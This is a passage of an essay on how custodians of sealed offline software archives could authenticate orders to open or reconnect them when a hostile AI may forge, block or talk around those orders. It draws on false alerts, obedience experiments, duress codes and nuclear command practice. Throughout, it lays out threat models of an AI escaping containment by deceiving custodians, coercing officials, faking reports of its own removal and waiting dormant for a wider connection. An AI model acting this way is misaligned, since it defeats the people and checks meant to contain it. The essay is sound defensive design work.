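Channel 44 went back on the air after the first cancellation. Its staff then noticed that neither that message nor AP's had included "impish". When the next cancellation arrived with "hatefulness" instead, they began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the lines. That word could not authenticate the message, because anyone who had read the original alert could repeat it.

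Even WGN, which had checked the alert twice, stopped its emergency broadcast at 8:46, when UPI told its customers that the alert was an error. UPI's message had no codeword, and WGN did not receive an authenticated cancellation until 27 minutes later. If custodians responded the same way, an AI would not have to block a genuine order to open an archive. It could stop their work by following the order with a plausible apology saying it was sent by mistake.

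A cancellation therefore needs the same authentication as an order. The simplest way is to give "cancel the previous order" its own number in the codebook and tag it with a fresh key. The authority should also rehearse sending it, since the warning centre's staff had trouble doing so in a hurry.

The centre's chief responded to the mistake by moving the real tapes to a desk drawer, away from the test tapes. The two news agencies also began confirming alerts with government officials before passing them on. One version of the broadcast procedure, now in the Ford Library, includes a reminder for the operator to check the tape and a telephone call to both agencies during the transmission. A custodian today can rely less on a telephone call than an editor could in 1971, but storing real orders away from practice orders is a good idea for any archive that keeps both.

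### A drill mistaken for an attack

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real missile attack. At 8:07 a.m., he sent phones and broadcasters across the state a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way.

The drill was badly designed. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to a US Senate committee on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains that a supervisor started it with a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The night supervisor had mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes earlier, and the day supervisor thought it was for the night shift, so nobody supervised the day staff who took part. According to Radio World's *FCC Finds Human Error Contributed to False Alarm*, the night supervisor chose the timing to train people at a difficult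 moment.

The state's investigation put more of the blame on the employee. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert, Top Administrator Resigns* (2018) reports that he was the only one who did not hear the word "exercise", and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Five minutes after the alert, an official told him to send a cancellation, but he sat without responding until a colleague took over his mouse. Both accounts can be true. A recording that contradicts itself will eventually reach someone who hears only half of it, and the agency knew about his earlier mistakes and should not have let him send alerts alone.

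People in Hawaii waited much longer for a correction. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* says the agency first announced the error on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. McGinnis says the checklist for the drill had no procedure for correcting a false alert. The broadcasters and telephone companies that relayed the warning could not have stopped it, because the system does not let them question an alert.

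According to MPR News (2018), the agency now requires two trained officers to approve every alert and test, gives supervisors advance notice of drills, and has a prepared text for corrections. McGinnis thinks a second officer would have prevented the false alert, since only one person believed the attack was real. At WGN, the second person made no difference. A second person can catch a colleague's misunderstanding, but not a mistake made before the order was sent if the order carries the correct code.

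### Nurses and an unknown doctor

Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested obedience to telephoned orders on real hospital wards. A stranger phoned each nurse, said he was a doctor, and told the nurse to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label, saying it was urgent. Hospital rules forbade nurses to accept such orders by telephone, but 21 of 22 set out to give the capsules, which were in fact harmless, before an observer stopped them.

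According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who obeyed had noticed the dose was too high but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The others never noticed. An archive has to prevent both failures. A checklist that makes custodians write down the result of each check would help those who would otherwise overlook a problem, but it would do little to stop someone who sees the problem and carries on.

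Simply Psychology reports that when 33 other nurses heard a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse. Custodians' assurances that they would reject a bad order are therefore very weak evidence that they would. The nurses who had obeyed explained afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with very different results. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards. The groups were small, but a fall from 95 to 11 per cent is much too large to put down to chance. At least three things had changed:

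- The drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, instead of an unfamiliar one.
- The nurses could talk to colleagues before acting, as they normally would.
- The caller used the name of a real doctor whom they knew.

The first two changes probably explain most of the difference, since one might expect the familiar name to make nurses more obedient. But Rank and Jacobson made all the changes at once, so we can't tell from their result how much each one mattered. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the experiments.

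An archive's custodians would start out more like the nurses of 1966, because they might receive only one real order in thirty years, and it would be urgent and come from someone far senior to them. Regular practice could help them recognise a bad order as readily as the later nurses recognised an overdose of Valium. They should also never have to decide alone, and any of them should be able to stop a check and fetch a colleague.

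### When the caller is a persuasive AI

London's officers thought up their own excuses for the missing checks, but an AI could supply better ones. It might tell custodians that a clerk had miscopied one digit, that a hospital would lose power at midnight, and that the authority had no time to send another courier. This story would be persuasive because all of it could be true of a genuine order.

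In the voice-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2026), people's willingness to comply depended mainly on how persuasive the caller seemed, even when they thought the voice was AI. If the same is true of custodians, teaching them to suspect AI would not be enough. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that persuasion will fail or be detected where several people must approve an action. The 1977 experiment gives that idea some support, although its caller was human and made a single short request. An AI could keep talking for days and approach each custodian separately.

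Custodians can avoid most of this pressure by refusing to discuss an order with anyone outside. One of them could take the paper at the hatch and copy only the digits onto a plain slip. Two others, who had seen only the slip, would work out the tags and write "valid" or "invalid", so any story that came with the order could not sway them. This is a suggestion, not an established procedure, and it works only if their answer is final. If the first custodian can overrule them, the AI needs to persuade only that person.

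### No discretion to waive a failed check

If custodians may never accept an order that fails a check, they don't have to argue about whether a particular failure is innocent. Under such a rule, SOE would have stopped trusting Lauwers's radio in March 1942. It would also have lost contact with some agents who had not been captured and had only forgotten their checks, but that would have done far less harm than continuing to trust his radio did.

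If WGN had refused unauthenticated cancellations during the 1971 alert, it would have gone on broadcasting an emergency for another 27 minutes, because every earlier cancellation lacked the right code word. Custodians who followed the same rule might go on opening an archive that the authority wanted shut. That is tolerable for an opening, which does limited harm, but reconnection should be slow enough for an authenticated cancellation to arrive in time.

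The nurses in Hofling's study already had a rule against telephone orders, but it did not stop them from following one. A written rule is therefore weaker than a mechanism like the submarines' second safe. An archive could copy that mechanism for reconnection. For opening, a mechanical lock might cause too many failures, so custodians would have to depend more on the rule and on one another.

### A duty to refuse without penalty

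Custodians must be able to reject an order from a furious minister without risking their jobs. The nurses expected trouble from doctors if they refused, and Marks's superior told him to keep quiet. An archive's rules could state that rejecting an order with an invalid tag is always correct, even if the order turns out to be genuine and the delay harms people. The people who send orders should have no say over custodians' pay or promotion.

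Custodians should be protected for refusing an order only when it fails a check on a printed list. If they could safely refuse any order that felt wrong, they might behave like the stations that ignored a valid codeword because of the time of day. Someone who thinks a valid order is mistaken needs a defined, time-limited way to raise the doubt, so that unease does not become a permanent refusal.

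### Drills that include forged orders

People predict their own behaviour so badly that the only way to find out whether custodians would reject a forgery is to send them one. Test forgeries should include the pressures of a real attack, such as an excuse for a wrong digit or a distressed courier who believes the story.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a team will reject forged orders. Suppose a team would accept one forged order in ten. A single test order would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, and ten would have a 65 per cent chance. Reaching 90 per cent would take 22 test orders, or five and a half years with one forged order in each of four drills a year. Custodians of archives that share a procedure could learn faster by comparing results, though they might still miss one weak team.

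Experienced custodians need this testing too. The clerk who sent the wrong tape in 1971 had 15 years in the job, and Williams says the Hawaii employee had ten. Custodians can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. American stations had received only tests for a decade, and Senator John Stennis complained that these had become so routine that many stations paid no attention to an apparently real alert. If every surprise order at an archive were a forgery, custodians would learn to reject everything. In the voice experiments, listeners who had grown warier of fakes mostly became worse at recognising real speech. The drills should therefore mix forged orders with valid practice orders, at irregular times, and score a wrong rejection as seriously as a wrong acceptance.

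### Clear marking of drills

KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC's final report on Hawaii recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in drills. US submarines already use separate wording for exercises, and an archive could go further by using separate keys. Practice orders would carry tags made with practice keys, which would be on coloured paper in a different safe. An order with a valid tag from a live key would always be real, even if it arrived during a drill.

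Under that last rule, stations would have obeyed the 1971 alert. That would have been wrong, because the warning centre had made a mistake that no receiver could detect from the codeword. The rule makes the sender responsible for preventing such mistakes, by keeping live keys well away from practice ones and having a second person check which is in use. If custodians could decide that a valid order was "probably a test", an AI could easily talk them out of obeying a genuine one.

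An AI could also claim afterwards that a real order was only a drill. Custodians should treat any such message like any other cancellation and ignore it unless it carries a valid tag from a live key.

A forged order sent as a surprise test does not need to be marked as a drill, and marking it would defeat the test. Custodians who follow the procedure will reject a forgery whether it comes from an examiner or from the AI, so the test can do harm only if they fail it. To prevent this, an examiner whom the custodians already know could wait inside the archive and step in before anyone breaks a live seal. The examiner should be able to stop an opening but never to approve one, in case the AI has deceived the examiner too. If a live order arrived during the test, custodians would check its tag, and the examiner would have no authority to stop them from obeying it.

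Hawaii first responded to the false alert by suspending drills until it had investigated, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). A short pause is sensible after a serious mistake, but an archive should set an end date for any pause. Custodians who stop practising will become less familiar with the procedure, and an AI with an accomplice inside the archive could spoil one drill to stop the rest.

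## What more than a valid code should be required before an archive is reconnected?

A valid code shows that someone with the secret sent the order. That person might have been threatened, might have lost the authority to give orders, or might sincerely believe something false. Before reconnecting an archive, custodians should also have evidence, gathered by people on site, that the equipment they are connecting it to is clean. They should connect only copies, in stages, and require a new order before each stage that exposes more machines.

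### A sender who is being forced

An AI could pay an accomplice to hold an official at gunpoint, and the resulting order would still carry a correct authentication tag. A duress code lets the official warn the receiver of the coercion while appearing to an onlooker to send a valid code. The security checks of SOE's wartime radio operators served the same purpose, except that a captured operator gave the warning by leaving the check out.

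Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, analyse the usual version, in which a person has one ordinary password and one panic password. An employee whom a burglar forces to switch off an office alarm can enter the panic password, which lets the burglar in but silently calls the police. Clark and Hengartner assume that the attacker knows such passwords exist and can watch the victim enter them. That leaves the attacker two ways to beat the scheme:

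- Repetition: the attacker makes the victim log in twice with different passwords, so one of them must be the real one.
- Random choice: the attacker makes the victim write down both passwords and picks one, which works half the time.

Demanding both the real password and the panic password helps an attacker in some systems but not in others. If a cash machine gives out marked notes in response to the panic password, a robber can demand two withdrawals with different passwords and know that one lot of notes is good. In the office, entering both passwords still calls the police. An archive can work the same way as the office if a single duress code makes the custodians disregard everything from that member until someone has visited in person. An accomplice who demands both codes then gains nothing, but the custodians have to wait a few hours before acting on any order, in case the duress code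 arrives second.

An attacker who picks a code at random is less likely to pick the real one when there are more duress codes. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words signalling panic. The victim never runs out of false passwords, and a typo usually produces a non-word, which causes an error instead of a false alarm.

For an archive's hand-worked tags, each member could have five cards for every order, in different colours and with different keys. Only one colour would be real, and the member would memorize which. The custodians would also know, and would treat a tag made with any other card as a sign of duress. An accomplice, or a burglar who stole all five cards, would have a 20 per cent chance of picking the real one at random.

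The AI might try to trigger false alarms by sending random tags. If the custodians checked one message every ten minutes and each order carried a single tag, random guesses would match a duress key about 21 times a year. With two tags per order, the chance of one or more matches in a year would be about 1 in 500.

This arrangement suits opening orders, for which each member sends a separate tag. A reconnection order comes from a meeting, where a member can report a threat in private. If gunmen seized the whole meeting, a member could spoil the order by handing over a wrong share, unless the gunmen had enough spare shares to detect the wrong one.

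Duress codes have limits however the cards are arranged. A captor who knows about them can threaten to kill a hostage unless the archive opens by Friday. If it stays closed, he will know he was given the duress code. Custodians can keep him from finding out sooner by giving every courier the same receipt. But Clark and Hengartner point out that an attacker can also succeed just by convincing the victim that he can tell the codes apart, and a persuasive AI might manage that. In *The Password You Hope You Never Use*, a survey of 281 people, respondents thought duress passwords suited critical institutions, but their opinions are weak evidence about whether a frightened parent would pick the right card.

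Members also need a safe way to replace forgotten codes. If they could replace them remotely, the captor would demand a replacement. Clark and Hengartner see no alternative, in serious cases, to setting codes in person somewhere free of coercion. Members could do this at the yearly rehearsal.

### Rival claims to authority

A minister may still have a working card the day after being dismissed. Custodians could not rely on the news to determine who was in office, because an AI could fabricate reports of a resignation, an election result or a coup.

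Custodians should go by a printed list of the authority's members received before the emergency. In peacetime, the authority would send a new list, with a tag, whenever a member left, and the custodians would cancel that member's keys the same day. During an emergency, they would accept nobody new except deputies already on the list. This rule could leave the decision with people whom a legitimate government had dismissed, but accepting other new members during an emergency would let an AI appoint its own authority.

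The size of the quorum also matters in a dispute. If reconnection takes five of seven members, two rival groups cannot both produce a valid order, because any two groups of five share at least three people. Opening takes only three, so a split of four against three could produce one valid order to open and another to cancel. The custodians could then pause until one side had tags from four members, which only one side can get if no member is counted on both sides.

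Deputies are useful if members die, but giving each deputy a copy of a member's share makes false activations more likely. If deputies had the same invented risks of compromise and absence as members, they would cut failed activations at a threshold of five from 15 to 0.2 per cent, but raise false activations about twentyfold, from 0.018 to 0.37 per cent. A middle course is to keep the deputies' shares locked away until two other members have confirmed in person that a post is vacant.

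Permission to keep an archive's machines connected could expire unless renewed, as American emergency orders to power companies do. Under eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the energy secretary can issue such an order only after the president has declared an emergency in writing. The order expires within 15 days, and renewing it requires a new written directive, so a government that has lost office cannot extend an old order indefinitely.

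The same rules are a poor model for checking who sent an order. They require the Department of Energy to use the "most expedient" form of communication but specify no authentication method. When companies asked for more detail, the department replied in the Federal Register (2018) that it would work with them to identify prompt and secure methods. Stockton (2018), in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, warned that attackers might disrupt the telephone and internet links that power companies use to coordinate. He recommended drafting template orders before an attack, much as an archive would print its codebook in advance.

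### An honest authority that has been deceived

Suppose all seven members are free and lawfully in office, but they all believe a forged report that threat neutralization, the removal of whatever is left of the AI, is complete. Their order to reconnect will pass every check described so far, but it will be wrong despite its genuine code, as the 1971 alert was.

Power engineers have practised for a similar problem. In a programme called RADICS, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran seven exercises between 2017 and 2020 in which teams restarted a small power grid while attackers kept interfering with it. The first two took place in laboratories, according to Defense One (2018), and later ones used real power lines on Plum Island, New York.

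In DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), programme manager Walter Weiss says that an attack can make the grid "not tell you the truth". If operators' screens show that a dead substation has power, nobody will go to restore it. BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* reports that attackers in the exercises cut operators' communications and sent them false data.

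*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a November 2018 exercise that simulated restarting a grid after a month without power. On the first day, the energy secretary, Rick Perry, ordered one of two fictional power companies to keep a disused laboratory powered whatever else happened. The company's staff assumed that their computers were compromised and sent workers to flip switches by hand, as Ukrainian companies had done after a real attack in 2015. To show that the laboratory had power, the organizers set up inflatable dancing figures held up by electric fans. An AI that could falsify every screen in a control room would still have trouble faking this evidence to someone who was there in person.

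The exercise tested whether the company could carry out the order more than whether it could recognize a false one. The habit of going to look is the part that would be useful for an archive.

Confirming that an AI is gone is harder than confirming that a building has power. If one computer in 100 contains a remnant of the AI, and inspectors always recognize remnants, checking 300 computers at random gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one in 10,000 contains a remnant, the chance is 3 per cent. No practical amount of sampling could rule out a remnant somewhere in the world's computers.

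But inspectors can determine whether a particular site is clean. A waterworks might have 300 controllers and computers, and a crew could inspect or replace every one and trace every cable. The members should therefore order a reconnection only to a site that has been found clean. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) takes a similar approach to factories hit by ransomware. Chiu asks what smallest set of trusted systems, people and suppliers could safely resume some limited production, rather than whether everything is restored.

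Inspectors also protect against a deception that fools every member of the authority, which a larger quorum cannot do. If such a deception has a 5 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier example, and inspectors independently miss a remnant one time in five, requiring their report cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The inspectors would have to travel to the site, use instruments from the archive, and send their report to the custodians with their own tag. If they reported to the authority instead, the AI could forge their findings too.

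### Why reconnection needs more proof than opening

A false opening does little lasting damage, provided that custodians unseal only one copy and leave the master and at least one other sealed.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores duplicates of the world's crop seeds in a Norwegian mountainside, works on this principle. The institution that deposits seeds still owns them, and only that institution can ask for them back. The first withdrawal came in 2015, when ICARDA, a research centre for dryland farming, requested its seeds because war had cut it off from its seed bank near Aleppo in Syria. It took about 38,000 samples, roughly a third of its deposit, planted them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed to Svalbard in 2017.

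Ownership made it fairly simple to decide who had authority, since ICARDA was still the same depositor after moving its staff out of Syria. The vault's managers also already knew the institution, and nobody was forging their communications. An archive's custodians could borrow the rule about who may ask, but they would also need the tags.

American banks have a closer equivalent in Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme for surviving a cyberattack that destroys a bank's systems. According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*, each bank copies its critical account data every night to an encrypted, unchangeable vault, separate from its other systems and backups. The bank also chooses a restoration platform in advance, which might be another bank, and sets out how it will decide to use the vault. The vault is for use when every other option has failed. Cohesity, which sells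 software for these vaults, describes staff manually restoring the encrypted data and carrying it to the platform on a portable drive.

According to ICBA, an association of community banks, the bank controls the vault, so it can authorize its own restoration without waiting for a distant authority. It must also test its plans beforehand. Still, *Thwarting Data Nightmares* (Martin, 2022) reported that nobody had needed to use a vault by December 2022, so the scheme's decision arrangements had by then been tested only in drills.

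A mistaken reconnection is harder to undo, even if the master stays sealed. The AI could corrupt the connected machines at a level that reinstalling their software would not fix. The archive can copy its software again, but it has a limited number of clean computers. The AI could also search the software for flaws, and the custodians could not take that knowledge back. Every other archive holding the same software would then be easier to attack.

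### Checking that the copy is clean

The archive may already have contained harmful code when it was sealed. Uptime Institute's *Sheltered Harbor* (2023) notes that ransomware attackers may hide code in a system months or years before activating it, so operators struggle to find a date when their data was certainly clean.

Keeping backups safe is easier than choosing which one to trust. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) corrupted the files that store an AI agent's memory, instructions and settings, then tried to restore them. Backups that the compromised agent could not reach restored the files exactly after all eight kinds of corruption tested. When the agent could reach the backups, an attack that also destroyed them left nothing to restore from. Taking an archive offline puts it out of reach in the same way. But Chen and colleagues told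 their system which backup to trust, and how to choose one remains unsolved. A recent backup may contain the corruption, while an older one lacks legitimate changes made since.

Chiu recommends choosing a backup based on evidence that it is clean, even if it is older or takes longer to restore. An archive could keep copies sealed in different years, with a printed record of what changed between them. If the 2027 and 2031 versions of a pump controller's software differed in a way the record did not explain, engineers would use the 2027 version. Comparing the versions would not reveal a flaw present in both.

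Older software also has more known weaknesses. These matter little while the machine is offline but could be disastrous once it is connected, so engineers may have to fix them first.

### Five stages from a sealed copy to a full connection

The table sets out one suggested way to reconnect gradually. It is not an established procedure, and the periods are only illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence needed first | Approval |
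|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseal one copy | A valid order, with the master and another copy still sealed | Tags from three members |
| 2. Check the copy | A second copy and printed fingerprints to compare it with | The same order |
| 3. Build an isolated system | Matching results from checks on two different makes of computer | The same order |
| 4. Connect it to one inspected site | Two weeks of correct offline operation, reports from two inspection teams, and a rehearsed way to cut the link | A meeting of five members, whose order names the site and lapses after 15 days |
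| 5. Extend the connection, site by site | The same inspections at each new site, and an explanation for any unexpected traffic at the earlier ones | A new meeting and a new order for each extension |

The first three stages need only an opening order because they connect nothing to an outside network. They can take as long as necessary, and engineers who find a problem can start again from another copy. If the waterworks can run on the isolated system, people will have water while the members consider whether a wider connection is worth the risk.

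The custodians would check that each inspection report on a printed list had arrived, covered the right site and carried a valid tag, and would refuse to connect anything if one was missing. This keeps the rule from the previous section that nobody may waive a failed check. The members, not the custodians, would judge at their meeting whether the inspectors' findings were convincing, preferably with the inspectors in the room.

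Chiu's plan for factories has a similar sequence of eight stages, from identifying what the attack disrupted to restarting under close monitoring. Before a restart, staff assemble what Chiu calls a proof-of-recovery bundle, which records where the restored software came from, which passwords they reset, what they tested and what risks remain. Chiu derived the plan from a review of published research and guidance, and nobody has tested it in a real factory. The bundle is still a sensible model for the documents members should see before they vote.

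The power grid offers better evidence that gradual reconnection is workable. CyberScoop reports that in the RADICS exercises, crews used one generator to restart the system substation by substation, and two mock companies worked to join their networks. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) explains that a repaired component could be reinfected almost at once if it was connected to one that was still infected, so teams checked each small step before taking the next. One monitoring tool alerted an operator when a circuit breaker received a command, and the operator could ask the person at the controls whether they had sent it. The article's author works for the organization that developed the tool, which is a reason for some caution about its praise of the results. Asking the person at the controls is a good safeguard whoever made the tool, provided the two people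 can speak face to face.

Ordinary American grid rules also treat connecting to an outside system as a separate decision. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, a reliability standard, requires each transmission operator to have a restart plan that a regional coordinator has approved in advance. The operator restores links with neighbouring operators under that coordinator's direction, because a mistake could spread beyond its own area. The equivalent for an archive would be to include members from outside the affected city among the five who approve stage 4.

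When permission for stage 4 lapses after 15 days, the crew should cut the link and go back to running the site offline. An AI could force this by blocking the renewal, but the site has already worked offline for two weeks, so people would still have water. If the link instead stayed up until someone ordered the crew to cut it, the AI could keep a bad connection open by blocking that one message.

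Two weeks without trouble at stage 4 would be only weak evidence that the AI had gone. Crude malware would probably show signs of its presence in that time, but a patient AI could leave one small site alone and wait for a larger connection. Stage 5 should therefore depend on inspecting or replacing the machines at every new site, however well the first connection has gone. Some sites may never need to reach stage 5. A waterworks that runs well on its own closed network gains little from joining a wider one, and its operators can carry by hand the few messages they need to exchange.

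## What should custodians do if no valid order arrives?

Custodians should send people to find out why nobody has been in touch. If the silence lasts long enough, they should open the archive offline, but they should never treat silence as a reason to reconnect it. An AI that cannot forge an order may still be able to block one, so the issuing authority needs many ways to deliver it. The custodians also need a standing order, an instruction given in advance, in case every delivery method fails.

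### Getting one copy through

An authentication tag exposes any change to an order, so it doesn't matter who carries or overhears it. The authority can send the order by shortwave radio, newspaper, noticeboard, a dozen messengers and a loudspeaker outside the archive. The AI would have to stop every copy to keep the order from the custodians.

US nuclear forces rely on the same principle. The Air Force broadcasts Emergency Action Messages by voice on publicly known shortwave frequencies. An operator reads a string of letters and numbers in the phonetic alphabet, then repeats it. Hobbyists record the broadcasts, but they can't tell whether a message is a drill, let alone forge one. An archive's custodians could listen for orders the same way, with a battery-powered receiver that has never been connected to a network.

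Britain sends orders to its missile submarines by several routes, preferably at the same time, according to Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019). Gower, a retired rear admiral and the Ministry of Defence's former senior policy officer for nuclear command, says the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message. But in 1990 an adviser told Prime Minister John Major that it was "inadequate and vulnerable", according to STV News' *John Major told UK's nuclear communications vulnerable*. Both could be right, because peacetime tests don't show how well the system would work under attack.

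Until recently, Britain's last-resort route for nuclear orders was a balloon that lifted a 1,500-metre aerial. Byline Times' *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (2026) reports that a unit of mostly part-time soldiers operated the balloon, and that for more than eight years only one of them could fly it. Britain lost it during a trial in September 2026. France has at least two balloons for the same purpose, with crews in different places. An archive should likewise have a spare for its last-resort route, and a second person who knows how to use that route.

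Sending an order repeatedly helps most when the copies travel by different means. If each copy independently had a 10 per cent chance of arriving, 44 copies would give a 99 per cent chance that at least one did. But 44 broadcasts on one frequency are not independent, since one jammer near the archive could block them all. Ten broadcasts, ten posters and a few couriers would probably be safer.

Sending an order so widely creates some new problems:

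- The authority cannot easily take it back, because a cancellation has to catch up with every copy. Gower says officials would advise a prime minister in any doubt to hold back a firing message until the last safe moment, for much the same reason.
- Orders that expire after three days need a new date, and therefore new keys, at least every three days. Keeping a valid order in circulation for a month takes ten versions, or twenty keys if each version has two tags.
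- The authority does not know when to stop. British missile submarines stay silent to avoid detection, so they never confirm that they have received an order. Custodians could send a receipt, but it needs its own tag, or the AI could forge one and the authority would stop sending too early.
- The AI learns what the order is. To prevent this, the authority can hide the order number with a one-time pad, since the tag gives away nothing about it.

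### The letters of last resort

The best-known standing orders are the handwritten letters in which each new British prime minister tells the commanders of the country's four missile submarines what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes writing them as one of the job's least known but most important tasks. The letters stay sealed on board, and officials destroy them unread when a new prime minister's letters replace them.

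Gower explains that the letters are meant to discourage an enemy from trying to prevent retaliation by killing the prime minister and the deputies and wrecking the communications system. For the same reason, the submarines have no locks that need a code from outside.

Nobody outside government knows what any prime minister's letter to submarine commanders has said. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) repeats four options that a "veteran nuclear planner" described to the historian Peter Hennessy: come under American command, sail to Australia, retaliate, or use your own judgement. It adds that senior naval officers have suggested a commander might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate. For *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026), Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents about the options. The ministry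 replied that it had none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters.

The public knows a little more about how a commander would decide that the state had gone. A 1983 Cabinet Office briefing describes the procedure for Polaris submarines. If there had obviously been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from Britain had stopped for four hours, the commander could open a letter from the head of the fleet. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter.

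Gower says only that the process on today's submarines has many steps and takes considerable time. Hennessy reported that one of the last tests is to check over several days whether *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, has gone off the air. No official document confirms this test, and the full list of checks is secret.

If submarine crews do listen for Radio 4, someone has to keep their instructions up to date. Naval Gazing (2026), a blog, describes the test as the absence of the station's long-wave broadcast. The BBC ended that broadcast on 27 June 2026 because the equipment was wearing out, according to RadioToday's *BBC sets June date for Radio 4 long wave closedown* (2026), though Radio 4 continues on FM and digital radio. There is no evidence that the closure confused any submarine crew, but custodians with a thirty-year-old list of stations could easily mistake a planned closure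 for a sign of catastrophe.

### Eisenhower's instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system

President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. He approved the instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). A later National Security Archive briefing explains that the instructions covered the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* adds that the heavily censored documents suggest Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement.

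This delegation is well documented, unlike most claims about standing nuclear orders. One of the instructions appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which sets two conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States must have taken place, as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff must be impossible. The actions the commander could then take are still secret.

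The first condition mattered because losing contact was normal. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, reportedly lost touch with Washington for part of every day. He passed similar authority down to officers who often lost touch with him. If silence had been the only condition, any of them could have met it on an ordinary day.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also requires the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they may be recalled before they reach their targets. Standing orders are safer when people can reverse the first step.

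The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that US intelligence tracked a test of it on 13 November 1984, when two missiles flew 40 minutes apart. He said the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action.

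Later accounts dispute the word "automatically" and describe a duty crew in a deep bunker who would make the final decision. The crew could act only if leaders had switched the system on during a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the military leadership had been lost. The system's existence is well established, and Russia has since modernized it, according to an Interfax headline translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. The only evidence of how much the system would leave to people is what former insiders have told others.

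### Why silence is weak evidence

A standing order leaves the AI no message to forge, but the AI can try to create the conditions that trigger it. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, raises this worry about the British letters, asking how hard it would be for clever con artists to persuade a commander to open one. They would have to fool the commander of a submarine hidden somewhere in an ocean. An archive, by contrast, stays in one place, and an AI that controlled the networks could switch off most of its links.

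Silence also has innocent causes. The authorities might have shut down the networks to contain the AI, and reconnecting anything at that stage would be dangerous. Even people on the spot may not know why a link has failed. When Britain's balloon broke up, gusts of more than 50 miles an hour were reported in the region, but Byline Times could not get the Ministry of Defence to say whether it suspected sabotage.

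Custodians can learn more from silence if they arrange to receive a regular message. A source told Byline Times that Britain transmits fire-control messages to its submarines twice a week. An archive's authority could send a tagged message meaning "wait" every Monday. The AI could block this message but could not forge it, so it could not make a dead authority seem alive. As with an order, the tag would have to cover the date.

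The authority should stop sending "wait" as soon as it orders the archive to open. Otherwise the AI could let the "wait" messages through and block only the order, and the custodians would wait indefinitely. If a one-time pad hides the messages' contents and the authority repeats both kinds of message equally often, the AI cannot tell which to block. This scheme and the rules that follow are suggestions.

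### Three defaults compared

Suppose the standing order sets a 30-day waiting period, counted from the last valid "wait" message. The authority's office is 180 km away, or nine hours by bicycle. The next message, due on day 7, does not arrive. The table shows how three simple defaults would work in three situations.

| Situation | Stay closed | Open offline on day 30 | Send people on day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
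| A storm cuts the link until day 20 | Correct | Correct | Correct, and custodians learn the cause by about day 10 |
| The AI has killed every member of the authority | Failed activation | Correct, after a delay | Messengers find nobody, but have no permission to open |
| The authority wants the archive shut, but the AI blocks its messages | Correct | False activation | Messengers return with a valid "wait" message |

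Keeping the archive closed risks a failed activation, which the AI can cause just by blocking messages. Opening it after a set period without a valid order risks a false activation. In that case, the authority did give the standing order to open, but the AI would have tricked the custodians into using it when the authority wanted the archive shut.

Sending people reduces both risks but exposes the messengers to ambush and leaves the archive with fewer guards. Custodians would still have to decide what to do if the messengers find nobody or never return.

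The best default is therefore to send two pairs of custodians out on day 8 by different roads and have those who stay behind open the archive on day 30 unless a valid message has arrived. If each pair has a 20 per cent chance of not getting back, and the risks are independent, there is a 4 per cent chance that neither returns. In the third situation, this is also the chance of a false activation, whereas the 30-day rule alone would always cause one. An AI that expected messengers might have both roads watched, which would raise the chance of both pairs failing.

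Only a valid "wait" message should restart the clock. If messengers could restart it by reporting that everything looked normal, the AI could trick them into doing so with only a staffed office and a convincing impostor. The engineers may still learn from the messengers' report what kind of emergency they are preparing for.

### Choosing the waiting period

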